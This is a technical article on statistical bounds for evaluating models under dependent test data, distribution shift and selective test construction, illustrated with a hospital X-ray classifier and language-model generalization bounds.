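
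$$\Pr\big[L_P(f) - \hat L(f) \ge \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/\chi}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the smallest number of colours needed. (Strictly, it is the fractional chromatic number, which can be a little smaller because an example may be split between colours.) For the reading test, we can give the 20 questions about each passage different colours and reuse the same 20 colours for every passage. Each colour then has 50 independent questions, and the margin is again 17 points.

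Zhang and Amini favour this method because it is often much easier to tell whether two examples are related than to measure how strongly. If no example is linked to more than $d$ others, $d+1$ colours are enough, so an evaluator can get a valid bound from a rough idea of which examples are related.

Janson's bound counts a weak dependence as much as a strong one, and a single large cluster can loosen the bound for the whole test set. *When Janson meets McDiarmid* (2021) gives an example with nine variables, three of which depend on one another while the other six are independent. The three need three colours, so Janson's bound is only as tight as it would be for three independent examples. Treating the sum of the three dependent losses as one variable between 0 and 3 raises that number to 5.4. The paper proves a general bound that improves on Janson's in such cases. Janson also proved versions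 that use the variance, which *Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces* (2012) describes as better for losses that vary little.

The method fails when every test example depends on every other. In *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction*, Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris (2025) regard the i.i.d. assumption as unrealistic for models that make predictions about members of a network. If any member can affect any other, however slightly, $n$ examples need $n$ colours, and the bound is no tighter than it would be for a single example.

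### Sequences that forget their past

When examples arrive in order, the dependence between them may fade with time. Today's X-rays may help predict tomorrow's but be almost useless for predicting next year's. A mixing condition makes this precise. *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) uses a coefficient $\beta(k)$ to measure the dependence that remains after $k$ steps. It is the most that knowing the past can change the probability of any event at least $k$ steps ahead, averaged over possible pasts. The sequence is $\beta$-mixing if $\beta(k)$ falls to zero as $k$ grows. The theorems also assume that the sequence is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't depend on the date.

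Bin Yu's 1994 method, which Mohri and Rostamizadeh trace back to Sergei Bernstein in 1927, cuts the sequence into $2\mu$ consecutive blocks of length $a$. Take every other block. Between any two of these blocks lies a gap of $a$ examples, so they are nearly independent. Yu's lemma bounds the error from treating them as exactly independent: it changes the probability of any event by at most $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the $\mu$ block averages. The same argument covers the blocks left out, and the held-out loss can be too low by $\varepsilon$ only if it is that much too low on one of the two sets of blocks. So

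$$\Pr\big[L_P(f) - \hat L(f) \ge \varepsilon\big] \le 2e^{-2\mu\varepsilon^2} + 2(\mu-1)\beta(a).$$

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that the number of blocks effectively becomes the sample size. Long blocks make the second term small but leave few blocks. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) combines this method with the previous one by applying graph colouring to Yu's blocks.

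Suppose a scanner goes in and out of calibration, with a 5% chance of changing state after each X-ray, and the patients are otherwise independent. The scanner's state is a Markov chain, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one, and $\beta(k)$ is at most $0.9^k/2$. With 10,000 X-rays in blocks of 100, $\mu$ is 50 and the second term is about 0.001. The margin at 95% confidence is 19 points, compared with 1.2 points for 10,000 independent X-rays.

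Most of that width comes from the blocking method, which treats each block of 100 X-rays as a single example, although the scanner has usually changed state several times within it. The correlation between the losses on two X-rays $k$ places apart is at most $0.9^k$, so the average loss varies no more than it would over about 530 independent X-rays.

The hospital also has to know $\beta$, and it can't estimate from a month of X-rays how much dependence remains after a year. Mohri and Rostamizadeh say that one can check mixing assumptions and estimate the coefficients in some cases, such as Markov processes. Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, considers the coefficients difficult to determine in practice.

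Even with the right $\beta$, the bound is on the long-run average loss. If the scanner is out of calibration when the test ends, the loss on the next few X-rays will be higher than that average. Mohri and Rostamizadeh therefore distinguish the expected loss on future cases given the data so far from the expected loss on cases independent of those data. They think the first is more realistic, but report that all the earlier machine-learning studies they knew of had considered only the second.

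### Martingales keep the margin and change the target

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality needs neither a graph nor a mixing condition. Take the test examples in order and let

$$\mu_i = \mathbb{E}[Z_i \mid \text{everything up to example } i-1]$$

be the conditional risk of example $i$, the loss to expect on it given all that came before. The running total of the differences $\mu_i - Z_i$ is a martingale. It behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game: whatever has happened so far, the expected next change is zero.

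This is enough to repair Hoeffding's proof. Instead of splitting the expectation of the product into $n$ factors at once, we take the expectation over the last loss with all the earlier ones fixed. Since that loss still lies between 0 and 1, its factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, as before. We then do the same for the second-to-last loss, and so on back to the first. The result is

$$\Pr\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mu_i - \hat L(f) \ge \varepsilon\Big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

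For 1,000 examples, the margin is 3.9 points again, however the examples depend on one another.

But the left-hand side now has the average conditional risk over the observed examples instead of the expected loss $L_P(f)$. As Lauer describes it, the conditional risk refers only to the path the process took, whereas the ordinary risk averages over every path it could have taken.

The bound may guarantee very little. It holds for a test set of a thousand copies of one X-ray, even though this tests the classifier on only one image. After the first copy, the conditional risk is exactly 0 or exactly 1, because we already know whether the classifier gets that image right. The held-out loss therefore almost equals the average conditional risk.

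Or suppose that on the first morning of the test the scanner enters one of two states and stays in it for the month. The classifier errs on 2% of X-rays in the good state and 8% in the bad state. If the scanner is in the good state, the held-out loss and the average conditional risk will both be near 2%, so the bound is correct for that month. But the scanner could enter the bad state the next month, raising the error rate to 8%, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. To conclude anything about the next period, the hospital must also assume that its conditional risks will resemble those of the period it tested.

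The guarantee doesn't predict future performance, but it can still be useful in an audit. It lets the hospital say how well its classifier performed last month, apart from luck, even if the mix of patients changed from day to day.

### One draw of circumstances

The scanner that settles into a state for a month is an instance of a much more general pattern. By de Finetti's theorem, an endless exchangeable sequence behaves like i.i.d. draws from a randomly picked distribution, which for losses of 0 and 1 is just a random error rate $\theta$. The probability of any particular sequence with $s$ errors in $n$ examples is

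$$\int_0^1 \theta^s(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\Pi(\theta),$$

where $\Pi$ is the distribution of $\theta$. One can think of $\theta$ as the classifier's error rate under the circumstances of one hospital in one week, with its scanner, its staff and whatever infection is going round. The test draws those circumstances once, and all its X-rays share them. As the number of X-rays grows, the held-out loss approaches $\theta$, which may be far from the average of $\theta$ over all hospitals and weeks.

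The theorem also explains why the variance has a floor. Once $\theta$ is fixed, any two losses are independent, so the expectation of their product is $\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]$ and their covariance is $\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] - (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2$, the variance of $\theta$. The floor $\rho\sigma^2$ is this covariance, so it equals the variance of the error rate across sets of circumstances.

If $\theta$ is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, its average is 5% and its standard deviation is 3 points. The correlation between any two losses is only 0.019, but even a million X-rays from one week provide no more evidence about the 5% average than 53 independent ones.

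That week's data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the losses are independent given $\theta$ and would pass any test of independence. The evaluator can discover the variation only by collecting data from other weeks or other hospitals, and the sample size is then the number of weeks or hospitals. With 20 independently drawn weeks, the standard deviation due to circumstances falls from 3 points to 0.7, but Hoeffding's inequality on the 20 weekly averages still gives a margin of 27 points. Consecutive weeks in one hospital are probably not independent either, since the scanner and most of the staff stay the same.

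### Tokens and documents

Language models are usually scored on every token of a text, and the tokens of one article depend on one another. Suppose a held-out set has a million tokens from 1,000 independently chosen articles of equal length, and the model's log loss again has a cap of 16.1. At 95% confidence, the Azuma–Hoeffding margin for a million tokens is about 0.02. This margin applies to the model's expected next-token loss, averaged over the contexts in these articles. To bound the loss on new articles, the builders can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 1,000 article averages, which gives a margin of 0.62 at the same confidence.

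*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) takes the second view in its model of text. Each document has its own context, drawn independently of the others, and its tokens are generated one after another under that context. The documents are the independent units, like the weeks in the hospital.

Researchers have used both kinds of bound to study why language models do well on text they were not trained on. These bounds apply to a model's loss on the distribution that produced its training text. Because the model was fitted to that text, the margin must also grow with the model's compressed size. A bound is vacuous if it is no better than the loss from guessing tokens at random. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) presented the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. Each document counted as one example,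 and compressing the models enough for such a small sample made them produce ungrammatical text.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) switched to the martingale bound, which can count every token as a data point. On a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound guaranteed a loss of at most 4.28 bits per token for LLaMA2-7B, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The limit for LLaMA2-70B, which is ten times larger, was higher at 6.39 because its compressed size is greater. Both were ordinary models that write fluent text, with their parameters rounded to two bits each.

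Lotfi and colleagues say that this covers new next tokens in contexts from the dataset, not new contexts. They argue that it is still informative because many different words can follow a given context, and a model can't predict them all from memory. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found correlations of 98% and 99% with performance on other tasks. This is weak support, because larger models in one family tend to do better on almost any measure.

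*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens the martingale bound by using the variance of the losses, as Bernstein's inequality does for independent examples. If $C$ is the model's compressed size divided by the number of tokens, the main term of the older bound is proportional to $\sqrt C$ and that of the new one to $C$, which is smaller when $C$ is below 1. Two smaller terms still contain $\sqrt C$. One is proportional to a measure of how much the losses vary, and this measure falls as models grow. The other comes from capping the log loss and doesn't depend on that measure. When $C$ is about 1/9, a typical value, the variation term adds only about 0.03 to the bound and the capping term about 0.47. The full bound guarantees that the loss exceeds the training loss of about 2 by at most 1.8, while random guessing would give a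 loss of 11. Finzi and colleagues, too, acknowledge that the step from single tokens to whole sequences remains to be understood.

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, bound the loss on entirely new sequences under a mixing condition. They assume $N$ independent sequences of $T$ tokens, each from a process with limited memory. Their bound on the average gap between training loss and expected loss shrinks with an effective sample size of $NT/\tau$ rather than $NT$, where $\tau$ grows with the time the process takes to forget its starting point. By their definition $\tau$ is at least 4, so the effective sample size is at most $NT/4$ even if the tokens are independent.

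A short memory doesn't guarantee a small $\tau$. The faulty scanner's next state depends only on its present one, yet the influence of its starting state takes dozens of X-rays to fade. So when Kavian and colleagues found that, in a series of hourly measurements called ETTh2, values more than about 24 hours old did not detectably help predict the next one, that doesn't by itself show that $\tau$ is small. Text may be worse, since an article about chess usually stays about chess until the end. If the influence of a document's start lasts through the whole document, $\tau$ is at least of the order of $T$, and the guarantee again depends on the number of documents.

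## Theorems for deployment data that differ from the test data

All the guarantees so far, for independent and dependent examples alike, concern the process that produced the test set. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, observes that most guarantees in learning theory assume an unchanging environment. But the hospital wants to know $L_Q(f)$, the expected loss on its future patients. This also depends on the shift term, $L_Q(f) - L_P(f)$, which stays the same however many X-rays the test contains. A theorem about deployment therefore has to bound the shift term, which requires an assumption about how $Q$ relates to $P$.

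### Covariate, label and concept shift

The probability of an X-ray $x$ with right answer $y$ factors in two ways, as $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)P(x \mid y)$. The common names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ doesn't. For example, the hospital starts to admit more elderly patients, but any given X-ray is as likely to show pneumonia as before. In label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ doesn't: pneumonia becomes more common in winter but looks the same on film. In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, as when doctors adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, so that the right answer for some X-rays is now different. (Usage varies. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, also counts a change in $P(x \mid y)$ as concept shift, which would cover a new scanner that makes pneumonia look different.)

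Label shift is the easiest to handle. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test X-rays show pneumonia, and the classifier misclassifies 23 of those and 27 of the other 900. Its error rate is 23% on pneumonia and 3% on everything else. If winter raises the share of pneumonia from 10% to 30% and changes nothing else, the overall error rate rises from 5% to $0.3 \times 23\% + 0.7 \times 3\% = 9\%$. The hospital can calculate this without labelling any new X-rays if it knows the new share.

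### Two elementary bounds

Without knowing what kind of shift to expect, the hospital can still limit its effect if $P$ and $Q$ are close enough. The total variation distance between them, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Write $z$ for a case (an input with its right answer), $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ for its probabilities under $P$ and $Q$, and $g(z)$ for the model's loss on it. Then

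$$L_Q(f) - L_P(f) = \sum_z g(z)\,[q(z) - p(z)] \;\le \sum_{z:\,q(z)>p(z)} [q(z) - p(z)] = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality holds because the loss lies between 0 and 1. The sum is largest when the model has a loss of 1 on every case that becomes more common and 0 on every case that becomes rarer. So if the distance is 0.1, a classifier with an expected error rate of 5% has an error rate of at most 15% in deployment.

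*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) begins with a similar bound, but its distance is twice the total variation, so the bound would allow 25% here. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version for a newly trained classifier, with separate terms for the distance between the input distributions, the average difference between the right answers under $P$ and $Q$, and sampling. Only the sampling term contains the sample size.

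The other elementary bound uses the density ratio $w(z) = q(z)/p(z)$, which is how many times likelier a case is in deployment than in the test. If it never exceeds some number $W$, then

$$L_Q(f) = \sum_z g(z)\,w(z)\,p(z) \le W\,L_P(f).$$

If no case is more than twice as likely in deployment as in testing, an error rate of 5% can at most double to 10%. For accurate models, this bound can be far tighter than an additive one. With a ratio of 2, an error rate of 0.1% could rise to at most 0.2%, whereas the additive bound for a total variation distance of 0.1 would allow a rise to 10.1%.

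Neither bound is easy to use. Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can accurately estimate the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions from finite samples. Two samples of X-rays, for example, will probably have no image in common even if they come from the same distribution. The density ratio is just as hard to estimate, and it is infinite if even one kind of case occurs in deployment but never under $P$.

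### Cases that the test could not contain

Suppose that 2% of deployment traffic is of a kind that never occurs under $P$, such as X-rays of infants in a hospital that tested only on adults, and that the other 98% follows $P$. Then no ratio bound exists, but the average can't move far. Even if the classifier is wrong on every infant, its overall error rate is

$$0.98 \times 5\% + 0.02 \times 100\% = 6.9\%.$$

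The hospital may find this average acceptable, even though the classifier is worthless for infants. In a million X-rays, it would make 20,000 errors on infants alone, and the test set contains no evidence about any of them. The hospital would also have trouble noticing the problem from the average. If it checked 1,000 X-rays in use and found 69 errors instead of the 50 in the test, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors, below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

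Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, add that concept shift is not well defined for such cases. It compares the right answers for an input under $P$ and under $Q$, but $P$ assigns no definite answer to an input that it never produces. Many theories exclude the problem by an assumption that Chen and Xia find under several names, including "positivity" in causal inference and "support overlap" in importance sampling.

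### Weighting the test examples

If the test data contain every kind of deployment case but in the wrong proportions, the evaluator can correct the estimate by importance weighting. Suppose 20% of the test patients are over 65, compared with 60% in deployment. The evaluator multiplies each older patient's loss by 3 and each younger patient's loss by 0.5, then averages over all the test patients. If the classifier errs on 10% of the older patients and 3.75% of the younger ones, the plain average is 5% and the weighted average is 7.5%. The weighted average is the error rate to expect in deployment if patients within each age group are otherwise the same there as in the test.

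In general, the weighted estimate is

$$\hat L_w(f) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Multiplying the loss by $q/p$ and averaging under $P$ gives the same result as averaging the plain loss under $Q$, so the estimate is unbiased. Covariate shift matters because the full ratio is

$$\frac{q(x)\,q(y \mid x)}{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)},$$

and the factors involving $y$ cancel only if the right answer for a given input hasn't changed. The evaluator can then estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. Angell and colleagues used the same trick for rare harmful answers, but their weights came directly from two language models whose probabilities they could read off. The hospital has to estimate its weights, and errors in them make the result biased.

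Even with perfect weights, the estimate can be very noisy. If the variance of the loss is unrelated to the weights, the average has the precision of about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]}$$

unweighted examples. In the example with older and younger patients, 1,000 X-rays are worth 500. If the weights never exceed $W$, Hoeffding's inequality still works, with a margin $W$ times as wide.

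The effective sample size shrinks rapidly as the test and deployment distributions move apart. For example, if the input is a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean moves from 0 in the test to 3 in deployment, then the weight is $w(x) = e^{3x - 4.5}$ and $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2] = e^9$, or about 8,100. The effective sample size of 10,000 test examples is then about 1.2. Half the deployment cases lie above 3, but we expect only 13 or 14 of the 10,000 test examples there, each with a weight of at least 90.

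The evaluator may also underestimate the problem, because nearly all of $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ comes from inputs near 6, which a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly not include. Applying the formula to the observed weights typically gives an effective sample size of a few dozen instead of one. Small shifts in many features also add up. If each of 36 independent features shifts by half a standard deviation, $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ is again $e^9$, even though no single feature looks very different.

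### The domain-adaptation bound

Domain adaptation is the study of how to train on one distribution, the source, for use on another, the target. Here $P$ is the source and $Q$ the target. Ben-David and colleagues looked for a distance that an evaluator could estimate from unlabelled inputs. Their idea was to ignore most events and consider only those that matter for a given class $\mathcal H$ of yes-or-no classifiers, namely the sets of inputs on which two members of the class disagree. Define

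$$D_{\mathcal H}(P,Q) = \max_{h,h' \in \mathcal H}\big|\Pr_Q[h(X) \ne h'(X)] - \Pr_P[h(X) \ne h'(X)]\big|.$$

(They write this as half of a quantity called the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence.) Then for every classifier $f$ in the class,

$$L_Q(f) \le L_P(f) + D_{\mathcal H}(P,Q) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal H}\,[L_P(h) + L_Q(h)].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves the minimum in $\lambda$. Whenever $f$ is wrong on a deployment case, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $L_Q(f)$ is at most $L_Q(h^*)$ plus the probability under $Q$ that they disagree. Disagreement doesn't depend on the right answers, and by definition its probability under $Q$ exceeds its probability under $P$ by at most $D_{\mathcal H}$. Under $P$, the two can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which has a probability of at most $L_P(f)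 + L_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The hospital can estimate $L_P(f)$ from the held-out loss, and $D_{\mathcal H}$ by training a second classifier to tell test X-rays from deployment X-rays. If the best classifier of the required kind is right with probability $a$ when both sorts are equally common, $D_{\mathcal H}$ is $2a - 1$. An accuracy of 55% gives a distance of 0.1, and perfect accuracy gives a distance of 1.

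Ben-David and colleagues concede that finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, and a worse one makes the distance look smaller than it is. The theorem's sampling margin is also very wide. It depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of only 10 and 10,000 unlabelled images from each distribution, the margin at 95% confidence is 57 percentage points. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) extended the approach from error rates to arbitrary losses using the discrepancy distance, and gave bounds based on a different measure of complexity.

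The remaining term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both distributions. It can't be calculated from unlabelled data, because it depends on the correct labels under $Q$. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating it usually requires at least some labelled target data.

A large $\lambda$ can go undetected when the deployment inputs are unlabelled. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the right answer is "yes" for odd numbers and "no" for even ones. The test contains only even numbers and deployment only odd ones. Each classifier in the class is a threshold that answers "yes" above some cut-off and "no" below it. Two thresholds disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, which contains almost equal shares of the even and the odd numbers, so $D_{\mathcal H}$ is only 0.002. A threshold so high that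 it always answers "no" has an error rate of 0% in the test and 100% in deployment. The bound still holds because $\lambda$ is about 1, but someone with only the test results and the unlabelled inputs would see a perfect score and a $D_{\mathcal H}$ near zero.

Developers sometimes try to reduce the distance by training a model to represent source and target inputs in the same way internally. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) explains that this can make predictions worse because making the representations alike leaves fewer classifiers available. In the bound, the distance term shrinks while $\lambda$ may grow.

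### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies three assumptions: that the unlabelled distributions are similar, that some classifier in the class does well on both (a small $\lambda$), and that only covariate shift occurs. It proves that if either of the first two fails, the remaining assumptions can't guarantee success for any learning algorithm without labelled examples from the target. It concludes that covariate shift, the most popular of the three assumptions, is rather weak.

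A similar argument applies to testing a finished classifier. If the test contains only adults and deployment only infants, covariate shift holds automatically, because no X-ray occurs in both. Two worlds could then have the same adult X-rays and labels and the same unlabelled infant X-rays, but opposite correct labels for every infant. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of infants in one world is wrong on 95% in the other. Since the hospital's data are the same in both worlds, no calculation from those data can guarantee an error rate below 50% on infants. One of the worlds is medically absurd, but ruling it out requires knowledge of pneumonia in infants.

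*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* also warns against trusting importance weights in training. Its proofs include pairs of tasks that a learner can't tell apart using its data, where weighting the training examples to match the target greatly improves the result in one task and badly damages it in the other. Weighted losses can still be unbiased, but only on average over many samples and only if the test data cover every kind of deployment case.

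Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related and when some classifier in a small class makes no errors on the target. In some settings, however, most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, and the number of labelled examples need not grow in this way.

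### Worst-case bounds and robust learners

If nobody knows $Q$, the evaluator can choose a set of plausible distributions and bound the highest expected loss over the set. Distributionally robust optimization takes this approach and also trains models to keep that worst case low. The assumption that $Q$ belongs to the set replaces "identically distributed". The total variation bound is a simple example, with a set that contains every distribution within 0.1 of $P$.

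Many recent bounds measure distance by optimal transport instead. The Wasserstein distance $W_1(P,Q)$ is the average distance that cases must move to turn $P$ into $Q$ under the cheapest plan. If moving a case by one unit changes the loss by at most $K$ (the loss is then called Lipschitz), pairing cases according to that plan gives

$$L_Q(f) \le L_P(f) + K\,W_1(P,Q).$$

Unlike the elementary bounds, the Wasserstein bound accounts for how far the inputs have moved. A new scanner that makes every image slightly brighter may produce no image that the old one could have produced. The total variation distance is then 1 and the density ratio is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is small. However, the bound assumes that a small change in the input changes the loss only slightly. A plain error rate doesn't satisfy this assumption, because a tiny change to an X-ray near the classifier's decision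 boundary can turn a loss of 0 into a loss of 1. The bound therefore applies to graded losses on models whose outputs change smoothly with the input.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive finite-sample bounds of this kind for three ways of training, assuming bounded data and a bounded, Lipschitz loss. They bound the excess loss, which is the deployment loss minus that of the best possible model for the target. The target's best loss appears on both sides of their inequalities and cancels, which leaves a bound on the deployment loss itself. For ordinary training, this bound is the best achievable loss on the source, plus $K\,W_1(P,Q)$, plus a sampling term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

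Distributionally robust training with radius $r$ replaces $W_1(P,Q)$ in the bound with the part that exceeds $r$, but adds a penalty that grows with $r$. The penalty is the most that a shift of size $r$ could add to the loss of the model that is best on the source. Robust satisficing, a newer method, accepts a training loss up to $\epsilon$ above the minimum and then makes the loss grow as slowly as possible with distance from the training data. Its bound replaces $K$ with a smaller multiplier but adds $\epsilon$.

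Neither method is sure to help. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a decision $x$ between 0 and 1 and a loss of $|1 - xz|$, where $z$ is always 1 in the source. Ordinary training chooses $x = 1$, and so does robust training with any radius $r$ below 1. The robust penalty here equals $r$, which cancels the reduction in the shift term for radii up to the size of the shift. Satisficing with $\epsilon = 0.1$ chooses $x = 0.9$. Its loss is lower than that of ordinary training if $z$ rises to 2 (0.8 compared with 1), but higher if $z$ falls to 0.5 (0.55 compared with 0.5). This fits their general finding that robust optimization is preferable when one knows the size of a shift but not its direction, and that satisficing can be better when one knows the direction but has greatly underestimated the size.

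### Estimating the shift from labelled samples

Chen and Xia try to turn the transport bound into something that an evaluator can calculate. They pair source and target inputs by the cheapest plan, with a small adjustment that makes the plan unique. They then measure two averages over the pairs: $S_X$, a transport distance between the inputs, and $S_{Y|X}$, how far apart the right answers are. Their bound is

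$$L_Q(f) \le L_P(f) + K_f K_1\,S_X + K_2\,S_{Y|X},$$

where $K_f$ limits how fast the model's output changes with its input, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how fast the loss changes with the output and with the right answer. Because the bound compares answers for nearby inputs rather than identical ones, it remains well defined when deployment contains cases that are impossible under $P$. In place of an identical distribution, it requires a smooth model and a smooth loss, plus labelled samples from both distributions.

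$S_X$ is hard to estimate for inputs with many dimensions. The usual estimate is too high by an amount that shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions. In 70 dimensions, halving the excess would take about $10^{21}$ times as many examples. Chen and Xia remove most of this excess by splitting each sample in half and measuring how far apart the halves appear to be. However, their accuracy theorems apply only above some unspecified sample size, so their method estimates a bound rather than guaranteeing one as Hoeffding's inequality does.

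Chen and Xia tested the method on data from a competition to predict how mutations affect the stability of enzymes. They trained a small neural network on the largest enzyme family and calculated the bound for each of 179 others. The actual errors generally lay just below the bounds, which is impressive for a theoretical bound. But the calculation used the measured stabilities in each target family, and anyone who has those can run the network on the same examples and measure its error directly. Unlike direct measurement, the bound separates the error into a part due to different inputs and a part due to different answers. Chen and Xia describe the method as enabling "pre-deployment error prediction", which seems right only where labelled target examples are available before deployment.

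### Changing proportions of familiar conditions

A stronger assumption is that deployment consists of the same conditions as the test in different proportions. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* supposes that the world switches at random between a calm regime and a crisis regime, with expected losses $L_0$ and $L_1$. If crises make up a share $\pi$ of the data so far and a share $\pi'$ of deployment, the shift term is exactly

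$$(\pi' - \pi)\,(L_1 - L_0).$$

The scanner has a 2% error rate in its good state and 8% in its bad state, so increasing its time in the bad state from 10% to 60% raises its overall error rate by 3 percentage points. Instead of assuming identically distributed data, this result assumes that each regime keeps its own distribution and that someone can forecast $\pi'$. The paper also proves that if the training data contain no crises, then in the worst case every learner incurs an extra loss proportional to the probability of a crisis, however many calm examples it has.

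The paper tests a penalty based on this formula on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices. The penalty replaces $L_1 - L_0$ with an estimate of how easily a classifier can tell the two regimes apart. Its rank correlation with the size of the shift term was 0.73 when it used the share of crisis days that later occurred, but 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, when it used only what was known beforehand.

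The higher figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the paper calculated both the penalty and the shift term from the same difference $\pi' - \pi$, which would make them correlated anyway. The lower figure is more informative. A classifier could separate calm days from crisis days almost perfectly, but this did not help forecast how many crisis days would occur in the next two years.

Majumdar instead assumes that deployment will exaggerate or reverse changes already present in the training data. He therefore keeps the data in the order of collection instead of shuffling them. A detector bets against the hypothesis that the sequence is i.i.d., and its capital grows when the examples change over time. If it raises an alarm when its capital exceeds $1/\alpha$ times the starting amount, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. The training method then looks for features that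 are useful for the task but don't set off the detector. In a simulated task, the colours of a robot's table and bowl changed slightly twice during training, and the robot learned to work with very different colours. But if one scanner took all of the hospital's X-rays, their order contains no information about what another scanner would change.

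## Theorems for test data and models chosen by looking at results

People usually add difficult cases to a test to make it more demanding, or try many models on it and report the best. Whether the score still supports a guarantee depends on how much we know about how they chose the cases or the model.

### Examples chosen with known probabilities

Suppose the hospital has an archive of 10,000 X-rays and can label only about 1,000 of them. A random sample would contain few hard ones, so the evaluator uses an earlier classifier to sort the archive into 1,000 hard X-rays and 9,000 easy ones. The evaluator then includes each hard X-ray with probability 1/2 and each easy one with probability 1/18, which gives about 500 of each.

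If the new classifier errs on 32% of the hard X-rays and 2% of the easy ones, it will make about 160 errors on the hard half of the sample and 10 on the easy half. Its error rate on the sample is then about 17%, although its rate over the whole archive is 5%. To recover the 5%, the evaluator counts each error on a hard X-ray as 2 errors and each error on an easy one as 18, which gives $160 \times 2 + 10 \times 18 = 500$ errors, or 5% of 10,000.

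This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of including case $i$, $Z_i$ is the loss on it and $S$ is the sample, the estimate for a pool of $N$ cases is

$$\hat L_{\mathrm{HT}} = \frac1N\sum_{i \in S}\frac{Z_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Case $i$ contributes $Z_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is $Z_i$ and the estimate is unbiased. The weights work like the importance weights for a shifted distribution, but the evaluator sets the probabilities and so doesn't have to estimate them. Choosing hard cases more often can also make the estimate more precise. If the evaluator decides on each X-ray independently, the estimate's standard deviation here is 0.58 percentage points, compared with 0.67 if every X-ray has the same 1-in-10 chance. Very small probabilities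 are dangerous because a single error on an X-ray with a 1-in-1,000 chance of inclusion would add 10 percentage points to the estimate.

### Examples chosen by other rules

Weighting cannot correct for examples that had no chance of being selected for labeling. If the evaluator labels only the 1,000 hard X-rays in the archive of 10,000 and finds an error rate of 32%, the error rate on the whole archive could be anything from 3.2% to 93.2%, depending on how many of the other 9,000 the model gets wrong.

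The problem is worse when nobody knows the rule used to select the test examples. If a radiologist has collected interesting X-rays for twenty years, we can calculate a classifier's error rate on the collection, but we don't know how likely any given X-ray was to enter it. The result therefore doesn't estimate an average over any population, not even over "hard X-rays" in general. Selection can also distort comparisons between models. If two classifiers each have an error rate of 5% and their mistakes are unrelated, then on a test set made up of the first one's mistakes, the first has an error rate of 100% and the second about 5%.

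Someone could also choose the examples after seeing the losses of the very model under test. From 1,000 X-rays with 50 errors, a person who reports results for only 100 of them can produce any error rate from 0% to 50%. Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, bound this effect. Their subject is the examples that developers put into a language model's prompt after looking through a data store, but the theorem is general. For losses between 0 and 1, the reported average over $m$ selected examples differs from the expected loss, on average, by at most

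$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{2m}}.$$

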